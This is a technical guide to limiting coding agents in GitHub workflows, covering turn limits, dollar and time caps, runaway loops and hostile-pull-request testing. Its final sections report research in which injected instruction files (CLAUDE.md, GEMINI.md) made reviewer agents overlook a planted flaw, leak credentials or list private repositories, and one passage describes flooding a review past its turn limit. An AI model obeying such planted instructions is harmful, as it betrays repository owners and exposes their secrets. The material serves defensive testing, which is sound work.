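In *More with Less*, Gao and Peng (2026) measured how many repairs a turn limit prevents. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues in Python projects that uses hidden tests to decide whether a patch is correct. They ran ByteDance's open-source TRAE Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 4.1, all 2025 models since replaced by newer ones. The agent had a file editor, a shell and a tool for declaring the task finished.

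Gao and Peng first ran each model without a limit, then set limits at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the turns it had used. Three quarters of the model's unlimited runs had therefore stayed within the highest limit. The three limits were about 44, 52 and 64 turns for Claude; 19, 28 and 44 for Gemini; and 39, 50 and 66 for GPT 4.1. After each tool result, the agent received a reminder of how many turns it had left.

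In two other setups, the agent started with a lower limit and got one extension if it ran out of turns. Claude, for example, started with 52 turns and could get 12 more. Each cell below gives the tasks solved out of 100, the runs that ended without a patch, and the total cost.

| Turn limit | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 solved, 0 without patch, $585 | 63 solved, 0 without patch, $408 | 62 solved, 0 without patch, $322 |
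| 75th percentile | 71, 3, $447 | 65, 4, $129 | 57, 3, $198 |
| 50th, extended to 75th | 70, 1, $387 | 64, 3, $98 | 59, 1, $174 |
| 50th percentile | 63, 11, $384 | 52, 24, $82 | 57, 10, $163 |
| 25th, extended to 50th | 64, 3, $324 | 55, 12, $78 | 57, 10, $123 |
| 25th percentile | 60, 16, $313 | 26, 63, $51 | 49, 26, $120 |

Setting the turn limit at the 75th percentile cut costs by 24% for Claude, 68% for Gemini and 38% for GPT 4.1. Claude solved four fewer tasks, GPT 4.1 five fewer and Gemini two more. Gao and Peng call this limit the "sweet spot". Tighter limits did more harm, especially to Gemini, which failed to produce a patch for 63 of the 100 tasks when limited to 19 turns.

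Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on what an unsolved task costs. Removing Claude's 75th-percentile limit cost another $138 and solved four more tasks, or about $35 each. A company might gladly pay that if its engineers would otherwise fix the bugs by hand. Gao and Peng turned off caching to keep the comparison consistent, and the price would be much lower with it on.

Starting with a low turn limit and extending it once cost 6% to 24% less than giving the full limit at the start, with about the same number of tasks solved. Gao and Peng explain that a high fixed limit wastes turns on easy tasks. That seems incomplete, because an agent that finishes early doesn't use its remaining turns. Both arrangements allowed the same total number of turns, but the number in the reminder differed, so the saving probably came from agents finishing sooner when told they had fewer turns left.

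Gao and Peng also describe a task in which Gemini, without a limit, misread an error message and spent 82 turns rewriting the same method, creating new errors and then trying to fix them. With a limit, it found a correct one-line fix in 35 turns. When they repeated each version ten times, the agent succeeded eight times with the limit and four times without it. In a second example, the agent succeeded four times out of ten with an extension and twice with the full limit. Neither difference is statistically significant.

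The main results come from one run per task, so differences of two or three tasks could easily be due to chance. The large drops at the tightest limits are less likely to be. For a current model, the method of measuring how many turns tasks take and then setting the limit at a percentile is more useful than any of the reported turn counts.

### Telling the agent how many turns remain

Gao and Peng's reminder was "You have X turns left to complete the task." To estimate its effect, they worked out how an agent unaware of its limit would have done. They took the runs without a limit and counted a solved task as failed if it had taken more turns than the limit allowed.

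| Limit | Claude 4 Sonnet, with and without reminder | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 60 and 24 solved | 26 and 20 | 49 and 24 |
| 50th percentile | 63 and 46 | 52 and 39 | 57 and 40 |
| 75th percentile | 71 and 63 | 65 and 54 | 57 and 54 |

With the limit set at the 75th percentile, about 25 runs per model would have stopped without a patch if the agent had not known about the limit. With the reminder, only three or four did. The agents could evidently finish many tasks sooner, but did so only when they knew about the limit.

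Ma and colleagues noticed the same problem while building their benchmark. Without a running count of commands used, agents tended to spend all 120 commands exploring the code and submit nothing. They give this as their reason for adding a count to every tool result but report no figures, so it is supporting evidence at most. However, they used newer models than Gao and Peng did, including GPT-5.6 Terra.

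A product may enforce a turn limit without including it in what the model reads. The simplest remedy is to state the limit in the prompt, but the agent then has to count its own turns. Claude Code can also run an owner's script, called a hook, after each tool call, and the script can add a reminder to what the model reads next. A script that simply counts its own runs will overstate the number of turns whenever the agent requests several tools at once. The owner should also keep the script where a pull request can't change it.

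The reminder only influences the agent, so the software still has to enforce the limit.

### Stopping when the work looks finished

A fixed limit is the same for promising and hopeless runs. In *EET*, Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to end runs based on how well they were going. Their system keeps summaries of issues that an agent has already solved and gives the agent the summary most similar to each new issue. After each code change or test run, the agent rates its confidence that the patch is good enough, and the run ends if the score is above a set threshold. If an agent writes several patches and then chooses one, a second check can stop it from writing more.

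The system cut costs by 32% on average across three agents and two models, and lowered the share of solved issues by at most 0.2 points. It ended work early on only about 11% of issues, but those stops seem to account for the saving. When the researchers turned off early stopping in one agent but kept the summaries, its costs were about 3% higher than without the system, whereas the full system had cut them by 28%. The summaries improved the decisions about when to stop. When the researchers removed them but still let the same agent stop early, its share of solved issues was 10.4 points lower, because agents stop too soon when they rely only on their own confidence.

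Guo and colleagues also tested Gao and Peng's extension method on two newer models, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, using all 500 benchmark tasks. They used the tight version, from the 25th to the 50th percentile, and calculated the percentiles from a separate set of tasks, much as an owner would have to. Costs fell by 41.4%, but the share of issues solved fell by 10.7 percentage points, close to the 11 points Claude 4 Sonnet lost at the same setting in the original experiment. The method compares well with a fixed limit of the same size, but much less well with having no limit. Guo and colleagues did not test the looser version, from the 50th to the 75th percentile, which had done better in the original study.

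Their average for early stopping includes Agentless, which gained the most. Agentless follows a fixed sequence of steps, so a turn limit does not apply to it. On the other two agents, early stopping cut costs by about 26% and barely changed the number of solved issues.

A small project is unlikely to build a system that decides when to stop based on the model's score of its own work. Even if it did, it would still need a turn limit, because a stuck or hijacked agent can keep running by giving its work low scores.

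### Choosing the number

The evidence supports a procedure that any owner can follow with a few weeks of logs.

1. Run the agent with a generous limit and record how many turns each successful run takes. For the fixer, success should mean that a person merged the repair, or at least that the full tests passed. Keep separate records for the reviewer, and for any other job with its own prompt. Claude Code reports the number of turns in its final result, and GitHub's *Cost Management* describes two commands that report it for GitHub Agentic Workflows, `gh aw audit` for one run and `gh aw logs` for many.
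2. Choose a percentile for the first limit and a higher one for the absolute maximum.
3. Remind the agent after every turn how many turns remain before the first limit.
4. If it gets there without finishing, tell it that it has a fixed number of extra turns, once.
5. Measure again whenever the model, the agent software or the kind of task changes.

Suppose 20 successful fixer runs took 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 16, 18, 19, 21, 22, 24, 25, 27, 29, 31, 34, 38, 43, 52 and 71 turns. Fifteen of them finished within 31 turns, the 75th percentile, and 19 finished within 52. The owner could set the software's limit to 52 but have the reminders count down from 31 and then announce 21 more turns. With the token figures used earlier and good caching, input costs about $0.28 for a 31-turn run and $0.63 for a 52-turn run. The full extension therefore adds about $0.35 to the cost of a run that may save an engineer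 an hour.

This is looser than any limit Gao and Peng tested. They took their percentiles from all runs, including failed ones. Successful runs are probably shorter on average, so the same percentile of successful runs alone would give a tighter limit. Their costs were also higher because they turned caching off. When extra turns are cheap, the limit matters less for saving money on ordinary runs than for ending the occasional run that would never finish.

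Twenty runs are enough to start with, but with so few, the highest percentiles depend on one or two unusual runs. An owner with fewer runs could set the limit at twice the longest successful run and tighten it later. The initial limit must not be too low, because the next limit is calculated from successful runs, which exclude any that the first limit cut off, and so would be even lower.

The fifth step is easy to skip, but models differ greatly in how many turns they take. In Guo and colleagues' tests without early stopping, the same simple agent made about 15 model calls per issue with GPT-5-mini and 68 with DeepSeek-V3.2. A limit of 30 would suit GPT-5-mini but would stop many DeepSeek-V3.2 runs that would otherwise have succeeded. The agent program also affects the count. In Kumar and Pandey's collection, one Qwen model had a median of 97 turns in one program and 134 in another. If a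 workflow uses the provider's default model, that model can change without anyone editing the workflow file, so the owner should name a specific model or watch for sudden changes in turn counts.

### A tight limit or a stuck agent

When a run stops at the turn limit, the error alone doesn't show why the agent hadn't finished. Anthropic's result also includes the reason the model last stopped writing, which can show that it was requesting another tool call. But that would be true of both an agent one step from a repair and an agent repeating a useless command, so the log is more informative.

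| What to compare | Limit too tight | Agent stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Which runs stop | Many, on different tasks | A few, often on the same task again |
| Last ten turns | New files read, fewer tests failing | The same error, or edits made and then undone |
| After the extension | Most runs finish | The run stops again |
| What to do | Raise the limit | Give the task to a person, or correct the prompt or tools |

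A check for repeated commands will miss some stuck agents. In Gemini's 82-turn failure, many steps differed because each faulty edit produced a new error. The clearer signs were that the agent kept returning to the same method, undid its own changes and began to edit unrelated files. For the fixer, the number of failing tests after each edit is a simple measure of progress. If that number hasn't fallen in 15 turns, more turns are unlikely to help.

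If the log is unclear, the owner can rerun a few of the stopped tasks with twice the limit. If four out of five then succeed, the limit was too tight. If most stop again or finish with patches that fail the tests, the limit was appropriate. The patches need testing because a run can finish without solving the task. Without any limit, all of Gao and Peng's runs produced a patch, but between 25 and 38 out of 100 were wrong.

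If runs that used to take 20 turns all start hitting the limit on the same day, the likely cause is a change in their environment, such as a firewall rule that blocks a package the tests need. The agent then spends its turns looking for a way around the block. GitHub runs an agent daily to check its own workflows for sudden jumps in turns, such as from the usual four to 18. A script that compares each run's turn count with the median would do much the same without a model.

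### What a turn limit does to an attack

Turn limits do little against prompt injection, because the harmful action may be a single command. In Daelman's attack on Google's issue-sorting workflow, the agent exposed credentials by editing one issue, which Anthropic's example limit of five turns would still allow. One turn can include several tool calls, and one shell command can do several things, so no turn limit above zero reliably prevents theft.

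A turn limit shortens attacks that need exploration, such as searching a runner for saved logins. It also limits the charges a hijacked agent can run up, but less precisely than a dollar cap, because turns vary in size.

An attacker could exploit the turn limit by submitting a pull request with so many files that the reviewing agent reaches its limit before it opens the one with the malicious change. If the project treats a lack of complaints as a good sign, the unfinished review helps the attacker. The workflow should report any review that reaches its limit as a failed check, and a person should read the files the agent did not review.

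## Capping money, time and repeated runs

A turn limit ends one run but doesn't control what each turn costs, how long a command takes or how many runs start, so those need separate caps. The settings below come from Anthropic's command reference, GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* for GitHub Agentic Workflows, and GitHub's list of limits for Actions.

| Cap | Setting | Default | What it leaves open |
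|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars per run | `--max-budget-usd` in Claude Code | None | The number of runs |
| Minutes per job | `timeout-minutes` | 360; 20 for the agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows | Spending within that time |
| Simultaneous runs | `concurrency` | GitHub's ceiling, such as 20 jobs on the Free plan; one agent job per AI engine in GitHub Agentic Workflows | How many runs follow one another |
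| Runs per user | `user-rate-limit` in GitHub Agentic Workflows | None | The total for all users |
| Writes per run | `max` on each type of write | Often one | Model costs, and writes by later runs |
| End date | `stop-after` in GitHub Agentic Workflows | None | Everything before that date |
| Account's total | The model provider's spending limit | Depends on the provider | Which workflow spends the money |

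In Anthropic's action, the dollar cap goes in `claude_args`, next to the turn limit.

### Limiting the number of runs

If an owner caps each run at $2, and new issues and pull requests start 300 runs a day, spending can still reach $600 a day. Adding a limit of five runs an hour allows at most 120 runs a day, which lowers the maximum to $240. Most runs will cost much less than $2, but the maximum matters when something goes wrong overnight.

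The $240 figure assumes that all users share one limit of five runs. GitHub's `user-rate-limit` counts each user separately, so three outsiders could start 360 runs a day, and the limit might not block any of the original 300. By default, it also exempts anyone with write access, though an owner can remove that exemption with an empty `ignored-roles` list.

Running an agent on a schedule limits its total number of runs. An agent that fixes issues and starts every 12 minutes runs five times an hour however many issues arrive, and each run can take the next few from the backlog. A reviewing agent has to respond to events, so its workflow needs a short script that counts recent runs and, if there have been too many, ends the job before the agent starts.

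Limiting simultaneous runs slows spending but doesn't cap it. Two-minute runs going one at a time could still total 720 a day, which would cost $1,440 at $2 each. The limit does help against sudden bursts. Without it, 20 runs could start together on GitHub's Free plan and commit $40 before anyone has read the first log, and an Enterprise account can run 500 standard jobs at once.

Queued runs and re-runs can add to the bill later. With the `queue: max` setting, GitHub holds up to 100 waiting runs per concurrency group, so a backlog costing up to $200 can keep running after the burst has passed. GitHub also lets people re-run a workflow run up to 50 times, and the agent starts with a new budget each time.

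An end date suits experiments that someone may forget to turn off. The `stop-after` setting takes a date or a number of hours, and GitHub checks it before the agent's job starts, so it doesn't interrupt a run in progress. GitHub also turns off schedules in public repositories after 60 days without activity, but a forgotten agent in a busy repository will keep running.

### How overspending happens

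In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) catalogued 63 confirmed, user-reported cases in which agents overspent. Khan searched the issues of open-source agent projects that had at least 1,000 stars on GitHub and either offered a budget setting or had an issue about runaway costs. Terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway" produced 167 candidates, of which Khan kept 110. The rest of the 110 included maintainers' admissions that a budget control was missing, requests for one, and a few borderline cases.

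The catalogue can't show how often agents overspend, because Khan chose projects partly because they had the problem and didn't have a count of the runs that went well. It also leaves out closed products such as Cursor. Khan then looked at 20 popular projects that weren't selected for cost problems and found similar reports in 12 of them. Only one person judged those reports, but they suggest that the problem isn't confined to the projects in the catalogue.

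A single user reported the largest loss, about $2,150. In another case, Claude Code got stuck repeatedly summarizing a conversation, and its user spent $235 in four days.

Khan sorted all 110 entries by cause. Retry loops were the most common with 27, followed by costs that the software hid or reported wrongly, with 22. Growing conversations and growing storage accounted for 13 each. Another 12 involved a missing budget control, and 11 involved agents that delegated work to other agents. Provider settings that the software silently dropped and images that used far more tokens than expected accounted for six each. A second person who sorted the same entries agreed only moderately, so the ranking is rough.

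Khan notes that in every case somebody paid before anyone fixed the fault. This is partly because an overrun that someone prevented would have left no report to collect. Because settings can be dropped, an owner should test a new spending cap by setting it to one cent and confirming that the run fails.

### Checking before or after a model call

LinuxJedi's blog post *When the Docs Fall Short* describes a test in which Claude Code, capped at $0.01, spent about $0.084 and then exited with an error. The model had written only 48 tokens. Nearly all the cost came from about 32,000 input tokens, probably Claude Code's own instructions and tool descriptions.

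The run exceeded its cap because Claude Code checks spending after each response. According to Anthropic, it calculates the cost from the token counts that arrive with the response, so the response that reaches the cap still finishes and counts toward the total. An overshoot of a few cents hardly matters with a $2 cap, but no cap can keep a run's cost below that of its first response.

Alternatively, the software can check the budget before each call. It estimates the most the call could cost and refuses the call if that exceeds the remaining budget. Otherwise, it sets that amount aside and, after the call, returns whatever the call didn't use.

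Suppose a run has spent $1.90 of its $2 limit, and the next call could cost up to $0.25. Software that checks the limit only after each call could let the total reach $2.15, while software that checks beforehand blocks the call, leaving $0.10 unspent and perhaps a repair unfinished.

Khan compared the two methods on an agent that kept retrying a failed step, with a cap of two cents. Two tools that checked the cost after each call exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, as did three agent frameworks that limited only the number of steps. Khan's own library, which checks before each call, never exceeded it. The 30 runs were nearly identical because Khan had turned off the model's randomness, but the library also stayed within the caps in another 160 runs with varying randomness.

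A single agent doesn't need a special library to enforce a cap. A four-line Python counter that used the same estimates also never exceeded it in 30 runs.

The weakness of checking costs beforehand is that safe estimates are high. Khan's default estimates averaged about six times the actual cost. In a trial with a five-cent cap, the library completed 22 tasks and refused the other 18 after spending only about four cents. For an ordinary fixer with a $2 cap, it is simpler to check afterwards and set the cap a little below the real maximum.

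#### Hidden reasoning tokens

Reasoning models work through a problem in text that the user may never see but still pays for. Khan puts this hidden text at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer. A 500-token answer could come with 25,000 hidden tokens, which would cost $0.375 at $15 per million.

Hidden reasoning tokens cause trouble for both methods. Software that checks beforehand can't predict how long the model will reason. In Khan's tests with extended reasoning, it set aside 12 to 40 times what the calls actually cost. Software that checks afterwards can count the hidden tokens if the provider reports them, but by then the owner already owes for them.

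Khan warns that a provider's limit on output length may not include reasoning, so an owner should check this for the model in use. Khan recommends the provider's reasoning controls, such as Anthropic's `thinking.budget_tokens`. At the same price per token, a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens would keep the reasoning cost of a call to about 1.5 cents. Claude Code's `--effort` option also reduces reasoning, but it sets a level instead of a number of tokens.

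#### When the reported cost is wrong

Both methods also depend on the provider reporting usage correctly. When Khan simulated a provider that reported only half the true cost, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded their caps. The average overrun across all sessions was 14%. Real errors are usually less severe. For example, the final token count may never arrive if software cancels a response partway through.

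Claude Code uses its own cost estimate, which Anthropic says can differ from the bill. It may report a cost of zero after a crash. An owner who adds up costs from the logs should treat a zero from a crashed run as missing data and compare the total with the provider's bill.

### Sub-agents that share a budget

A counter that works for one agent can fail when several run in parallel. Khan gave three sub-agents a shared budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. The software estimated that each sub-agent's call would cost 31 units, and the actual cost was 23.

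In the version that failed, all three sub-agents checked the budget before any of them had recorded its spending. Each found 60 units available and went ahead, so together they spent 69. Programmers prevent this with a lock, which lets only one sub-agent at a time check the budget and set money aside.

| How the sub-agents shared the budget | Budget | Sub-agents that ran | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
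| Shared total, no lock | 60 | 3 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared total, with a lock | 60 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| One third each | 60 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| One third each | 100 | 3 | 0 of 30 |

The safe versions rejected work that would have fit within the budget. Two sub-agents would have used only 46 units, but with the lock, the first one reserved 31, leaving 29, which was less than the next one's estimate. With equal shares, each sub-agent had 20 units and none could start.

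Khan built this test to trigger the fault, so it shows how the overspending happens but not how often. Claude Code counts sub-agents' spending toward the main cap. Since version 2.1.217, it also blocks new sub-agents once spending reaches the cap and stops those running in the background. But because it checks spending after each response, every response under way can still add to the bill. If spending is just below a $2 cap while a main agent and three sub-agents are each in the middle of a 15-cent response, the run could finish at about $2.60.

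Separate pipeline runs have the same problem on a larger scale. They usually happen on different machines, so a lock inside one program can't coordinate them. The simplest solution is again a fixed share for each run, set by a per-run cap. The total is then predictable as long as something limits the number of runs.

### Choosing a time limit

A time limit stops some failures that a turn limit misses. If a test hangs, the agent may wait for hours within one turn. GitHub would end the job after six hours, or after five days if it runs on a company's own machines.

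The agent's step should have a shorter time limit than the whole job, so that later steps still have time to save the log and any useful patch. GitHub Agentic Workflows does much the same by applying its default 20-minute limit to the agent's step.

Twenty minutes is probably enough for most reviews, but it may be too short for a difficult repair. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) recorded an average of 41.6 minutes per task for a large open-weight model on SWE-bench Verified. Running commands took less than 5% of that time and the rest was mostly the model, so the timings depend heavily on their hardware. A faster service could finish the same work much sooner.

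Zhou and colleagues used the recordings to simulate a timeout cascade. A small, cheap model tries each task first, and if it runs out of time or its patch fails the tests, the large model starts over. They tried time limits of up to 120 minutes for the small model on 466 tasks.

Very short limits stopped the small model on tasks it would have solved, and the large model then had to redo the work. The longest limit cut computing time the most, by 16.4%, without lowering the share of tasks solved. But the average task took 84.5 minutes, about twice as long as with the large model alone.

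The results don't justify giving every agent two hours, because Zhou and colleagues tested one pair of models and measured computing time, whereas most owners pay by the token. They also used the benchmark's tests to decide whether a patch had failed, and a real project's tests may miss a bad patch. A cascade might suit an agent that fixes code overnight, if the job's time limit allows both attempts, but a developer waiting for a review probably wouldn't accept the delay.

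Very short limits cause the same loss in other settings too. As with turns, an owner can start with a time limit of twice the longest successful run. A time limit needs more slack than a turn limit because the same work takes longer when the provider is busy.

### Loops between workflows

A workflow can start another workflow that starts the first one again. Every run may be short and cheap, so no per-run limit stops the loop. A fixer could get into one like this:

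1. The fixer pushes a repair.
2. The push starts the project's tests.
3. The tests fail.
4. The failure starts the fixer again.

The job token normally prevents this loop, because commits made with it don't start workflows. An owner who switches to an app's token so that the tests run, as Anthropic suggests, loses that protection. The bot check would still stop the loop, unless the owner has listed the fixer's app as allowed.

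Suppose each repair takes six minutes and costs $0.40, and the tests take four minutes, so the loop repeats every ten minutes. Between 6 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday, it would run 378 times and cost about $151. Each run would stay well under a $2 cap and a 20-minute limit. Even a limit of five runs an hour would only reduce the bill to $126.

A limit on attempts works much better. Before the agent starts, a script can count the fixer's earlier commits on the branch and hand the failure to a person after three. At $2 per run, one failure costs about $6 at most. The script has to keep the count on GitHub because a new runner has no data from earlier runs. If the fixer opens a new branch for each attempt, the script should count attempts per failing test instead, because the per-branch count will never get past one.

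Loops grow much faster when each run starts several others. If every run starts three more, the fifth generation alone has 243 runs. GitHub Agentic Workflows therefore lets each run start only one other workflow by default, after a five-second delay. This prevents exponential growth, but a chain in which each run starts one more can still continue indefinitely. Owners can require a person's approval before one workflow starts another, which would stop the chain after the first run.

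A reviewer agent and a fixer agent can also trigger each other in a loop, where each commit prompts a review and each review prompts a commit. Anthropic's review skill skips pull requests that already have a comment from Claude, which should end the loop after one review. But that rule is an instruction to the model, so a script should enforce it as well.

### Limiting the path that repeats

A correctly set limit can still fail to cover the steps that repeat. *When Agents Do Not Stop* tested for this with IAL-Scan, a program that looks for endless loops in agents written in Python. IAL-Scan maps which steps can lead to which others, finds circular paths that include something costly, such as a model call, and checks whether a firm limit covers each path. A language model then removes likely false alarms.

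*When Agents Do Not Stop* reports a scan of 6,549 repositories with IAL-Scan, which flagged 74 potentially endless loops. The tool's developers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, by reading the code, not by observing endless runs. Retries without a limit accounted for 17 of the confirmed loops, repeated tool calls for 16, and conversations between agents for 14.

One of the loops was in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returned an empty answer, the program added a message requesting a real one and tried again, with no limit on attempts. Each retry cost more than the last because the conversation had grown. Another program called a model repeatedly and stopped only when the model's output contained no request for a web search.

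The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, which is not a reliable estimate of how common the fault is. IAL-Scan supports only eight frameworks, and when its developers reviewed the results of other methods, they found seven loops it had missed. It also reads Python code, not workflow files, so it would not find a loop between two GitHub workflows.

The six false alarms are useful to an auditor because each loop had a limit in a place where the program failed to recognize it. One relied on a framework's default of three iterations. Asking a coding agent to look for missing limits helps only partly. OpenAI's Codex found 50 of the 68 loops and ran out of time or failed on 75 of the 264 projects it examined.

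Claude Code's turn and spending limits reset at different points. According to Anthropic, if a program sends further messages during a session and one is still waiting when the turn limit ends a turn, that message gets a new turn count, but the spending total carries over. When someone resumes a saved session in a new run, earlier spending no longer counts toward the cap. A script that keeps resuming the agent until the tests pass could therefore use many times the turns and money that the limits allow in a single run.

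To choose the right limit, an owner should ask what starts the next repetition.

| What repeats | A limit that doesn't cover it | A limit that does |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls within one run | Simultaneous runs | Turn limit or dollar cap |
| A script restarting the agent | The agent's turn limit | Number of restarts, or the job's time limit |
| Workflows starting each other | Any limit on one run | Attempts per failure, counted on GitHub |
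| Many people opening issues | Runs per user | Total runs per hour |

### The account's total

A spending limit at the model provider covers all these paths, including ones the owner hasn't thought of. Khan lists organization-wide limits at OpenAI, limits for each workspace at Anthropic, and budget controls at Amazon that can cut off a service automatically. The provider enforces them, so a faulty script on the runner can't bypass them.

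The drawback is that when the account reaches the limit, everything using it stops. An owner can reduce the damage by giving the pipeline its own workspace and key, so that a runaway fixer doesn't also cut off the company's product.

A monthly limit can still allow a large loss in a few days. Suppose the agents normally cost $20 a day and the owner sets the limit at $900 a month. If a fault at the start of the month raised spending to $240 a day, the maximum in the earlier example, the agents would reach the limit in less than four days and the project would have no agents for the rest of the month. An alert when spending reaches $40 in one day would warn the owner much sooner, provided somebody reads it.

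## Testing the restrictions with hostile pull requests

A restriction can look correct in the workflow file and still fail. Anthropic's action once let any GitHub App past its write-access check, and older versions of Gemini CLI ignored detailed command lists in one mode. An owner can find faults like these by attacking a copy of the workflow. GitInject, which Isbarov and colleagues released in June 2026 and later revised, automates such attacks on live workflows. The researchers also used it to compare several defences.

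### How GitInject runs an attack

For each run, GitInject creates a public repository on GitHub and adds the workflow, source files and any secrets the workflow needs. It then opens a pull request or issue containing the hostile text, and GitHub starts the workflow as it would for any other event. When the run ends, GitInject collects the logs, checks what happened and deletes the repository. The test uses a real runner with its sandbox, network rules and stored credentials, without putting anyone else's project at risk.

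Isbarov and colleagues wrote eleven attacks and tried them on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, mostly using the providers' own example workflows. Not every attack suits every product, so they had 23 combinations of attack and product. In the table, a combination counts as successful if the attack worked with at least one model.

| Attacker's goal | Combinations tried | Successful |
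|---|---|---|
| Steal a credential | 10 | 5 |
| Make the reviewer overlook a flaw | 6 | 5 |
| List the owner's private repositories | 3 | 1 |
| Run up the owner's bill | 4 | 4 |

The successful attack on private repositories used Cline's workflow, which let anyone start the agent by mentioning it in a comment. The agent then listed the owner's private repositories in a public reply.

The researchers ran each attack five times with each model they tested it on. On GitHub, the five runs always agreed.

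GitInject has two kinds of judge. The first is ordinary code that checks what changed on GitHub, such as whether a comment now contains a token. Hostile text can't alter its rules. But when a reviewer overlooks a flaw, a fixed rule can't detect this from changes on GitHub, so a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, compares the review with a written description of what the reviewer should have found. That model followed hostile instruction files elsewhere in the study, so it was sensible of the researchers to check each of these verdicts by hand.

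Isbarov and colleagues describe the attacker as an outsider who can only open pull requests and post comments. That description fits the Gemini tests, because the researchers switched that workflow to `pull_request_target` so that pull requests from forks would receive secrets. The Claude and Codex review workflows ran on `pull_request`, which does not give forks the API key on a public repository. With default settings, those attacks would probably work only from a branch inside the repository, unless the owner had chosen a riskier trigger.

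### Instructions in a configuration file

Coding agents learn a project's conventions from an instruction file. Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md`, Codex reads `AGENTS.md` and Gemini CLI reads `GEMINI.md`. Before the agent looks at the change, the software loads this file and presents it to the model as guidance from the project's owner.

In a pull request workflow, the checkout step usually copies the proposed version of the repository onto the runner. If the pull request adds or edits an instruction file, the agent loads the attacker's version. The attacker can then instruct the agent reviewing the pull request before the change is merged.

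One of the attacks added a module meant to protect a website against forged requests. The module compared secret tokens in a way that could leak them through small timing differences, but a code comment falsely described the comparison as safe from such leaks. The pull request also included a `CLAUDE.md` that placed this kind of code outside the scope of the review. Claude described the comparison as appropriate and raised only issues unrelated to security. Without the `CLAUDE.md`, Claude found the flaw.

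The same text often failed when the researchers put it in the pull request's description instead of an instruction file. The model receives a description as material to work on, and recent models often refuse instructions they find there. An instruction file is presented to the model as the owner's own words, and the model can't tell who wrote it. The researchers made 14 direct comparisons between the two routes, using the seven models that had followed the attack's instructions in at least one file. The attack worked only through the file in ten comparisons and through both routes in the other four.

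In one attack, whether the Gemini models obeyed depended on where the instruction appeared. Gemini CLI removes its API key from the environment of the commands it starts, but an agent with a shell could still recover the key from the parent program. All three Gemini models ignored an instruction to do this in the pull request description but obeyed it in `GEMINI.md`.

These results don't seem to depend on the attacks' exact wording. The researchers had a model rewrite two of the attacks ten times for each route and tried every version once on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The attacks worked in all 20 instruction files and failed in all 20 descriptions.

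Isbarov and colleagues also adapted the two attacks to GitLab and to an agent on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The instruction file worked in all five runs of both attacks on both sites. On GitLab the description failed every time, as on GitHub. On Hugging Face a description was enough to steal a token in all five runs and to mislead the reviewer in one. They suspect that the agent there doesn't separate the owner's instructions from the contributor's text, but they didn't confirm this. An owner who moves an agent to another platform should therefore repeat the tests there.

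### Results by model

The table shows how many attacks worked against each model. It leaves out two tests on Cline and the attempts to run up a bill.

| Model | Through a description or issue | Through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
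| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in the study, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted both instruction files, but the most capable Gemini model followed both. The study included only two such attacks per model, too few to show whether resistance comes from general ability, particular training or the instructions that each product adds.

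All three companies have since released stronger models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a general test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The test doesn't establish how Opus 5 treats an instruction file that a pull request has added. Newer models are also not always more resistant. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust to prompt injection than Opus 4.7.

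#### Fixes to the software

The providers have also changed how their software loads these files. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026), Anthropic's action used to accept a pull request's version of `.mcp.json`, a file that lists extra tool servers for the agent to start. An attacker could use that file to run any program on the runner and steal the workflow's secrets. From version 1.0.74 on, before the agent starts, the action restores the file and the `.claude` folder from the base branch, which is the branch the pull request would change.

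By late April 2026 the action also restored a `CLAUDE.md` in the repository's top folder, so GitInject's results for Claude may not hold for a current version. But it missed copies in subfolders, which Claude Code also loads, as the developer mahangu (2026) explained in a proposed repair, *fix*. An owner who tests whether the action restores `CLAUDE.md` should therefore try a file in a subfolder too. Anthropic's *Security* guide warns that a simpler version of the action, `claude-code-base-action`, restores nothing. For workflows that run with secrets, the guide recommends keeping the base branch in the main folder and putting the pull request's files in a subfolder.

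Google's Gemini CLI had a similar problem. The Hacker News (2026) cites a finding by the security firm Novee that an outsider could get the tool to load hostile content as configuration and run commands before its sandbox started. Google fixed the flaw in version 0.1.22 of its action.

Restoring files from the base branch protects only against files in the pull request itself. NVIDIA reported a weakness in Codex in which a hostile `AGENTS.md` arrived indirectly. If installing a package can create an instruction file, the owner also needs to check the folder for one after installation and before the agent starts.

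### How well each restriction worked

Isbarov and colleagues then tested the defences on nine of the attacks, leaving out the two that arrive through issues. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks to see how much each defence hindered their work. The tasks included finding a security flaw, noticing missing tests and recognizing that something resembling a secret was harmless.

| Restriction | Useful tasks kept, of 5 | Attacks that succeeded, of 9 | What still worked |
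|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | Everything |
| Credentials not saved at checkout | 5 | 6 | Four misled reviews, theft of Gemini's API key, the bill |
| Restricted tools | 4 | 5 | Four misled reviews, the bill |
| Markdown files removed | 4 | 3 | Both attacks through the description, the bill |
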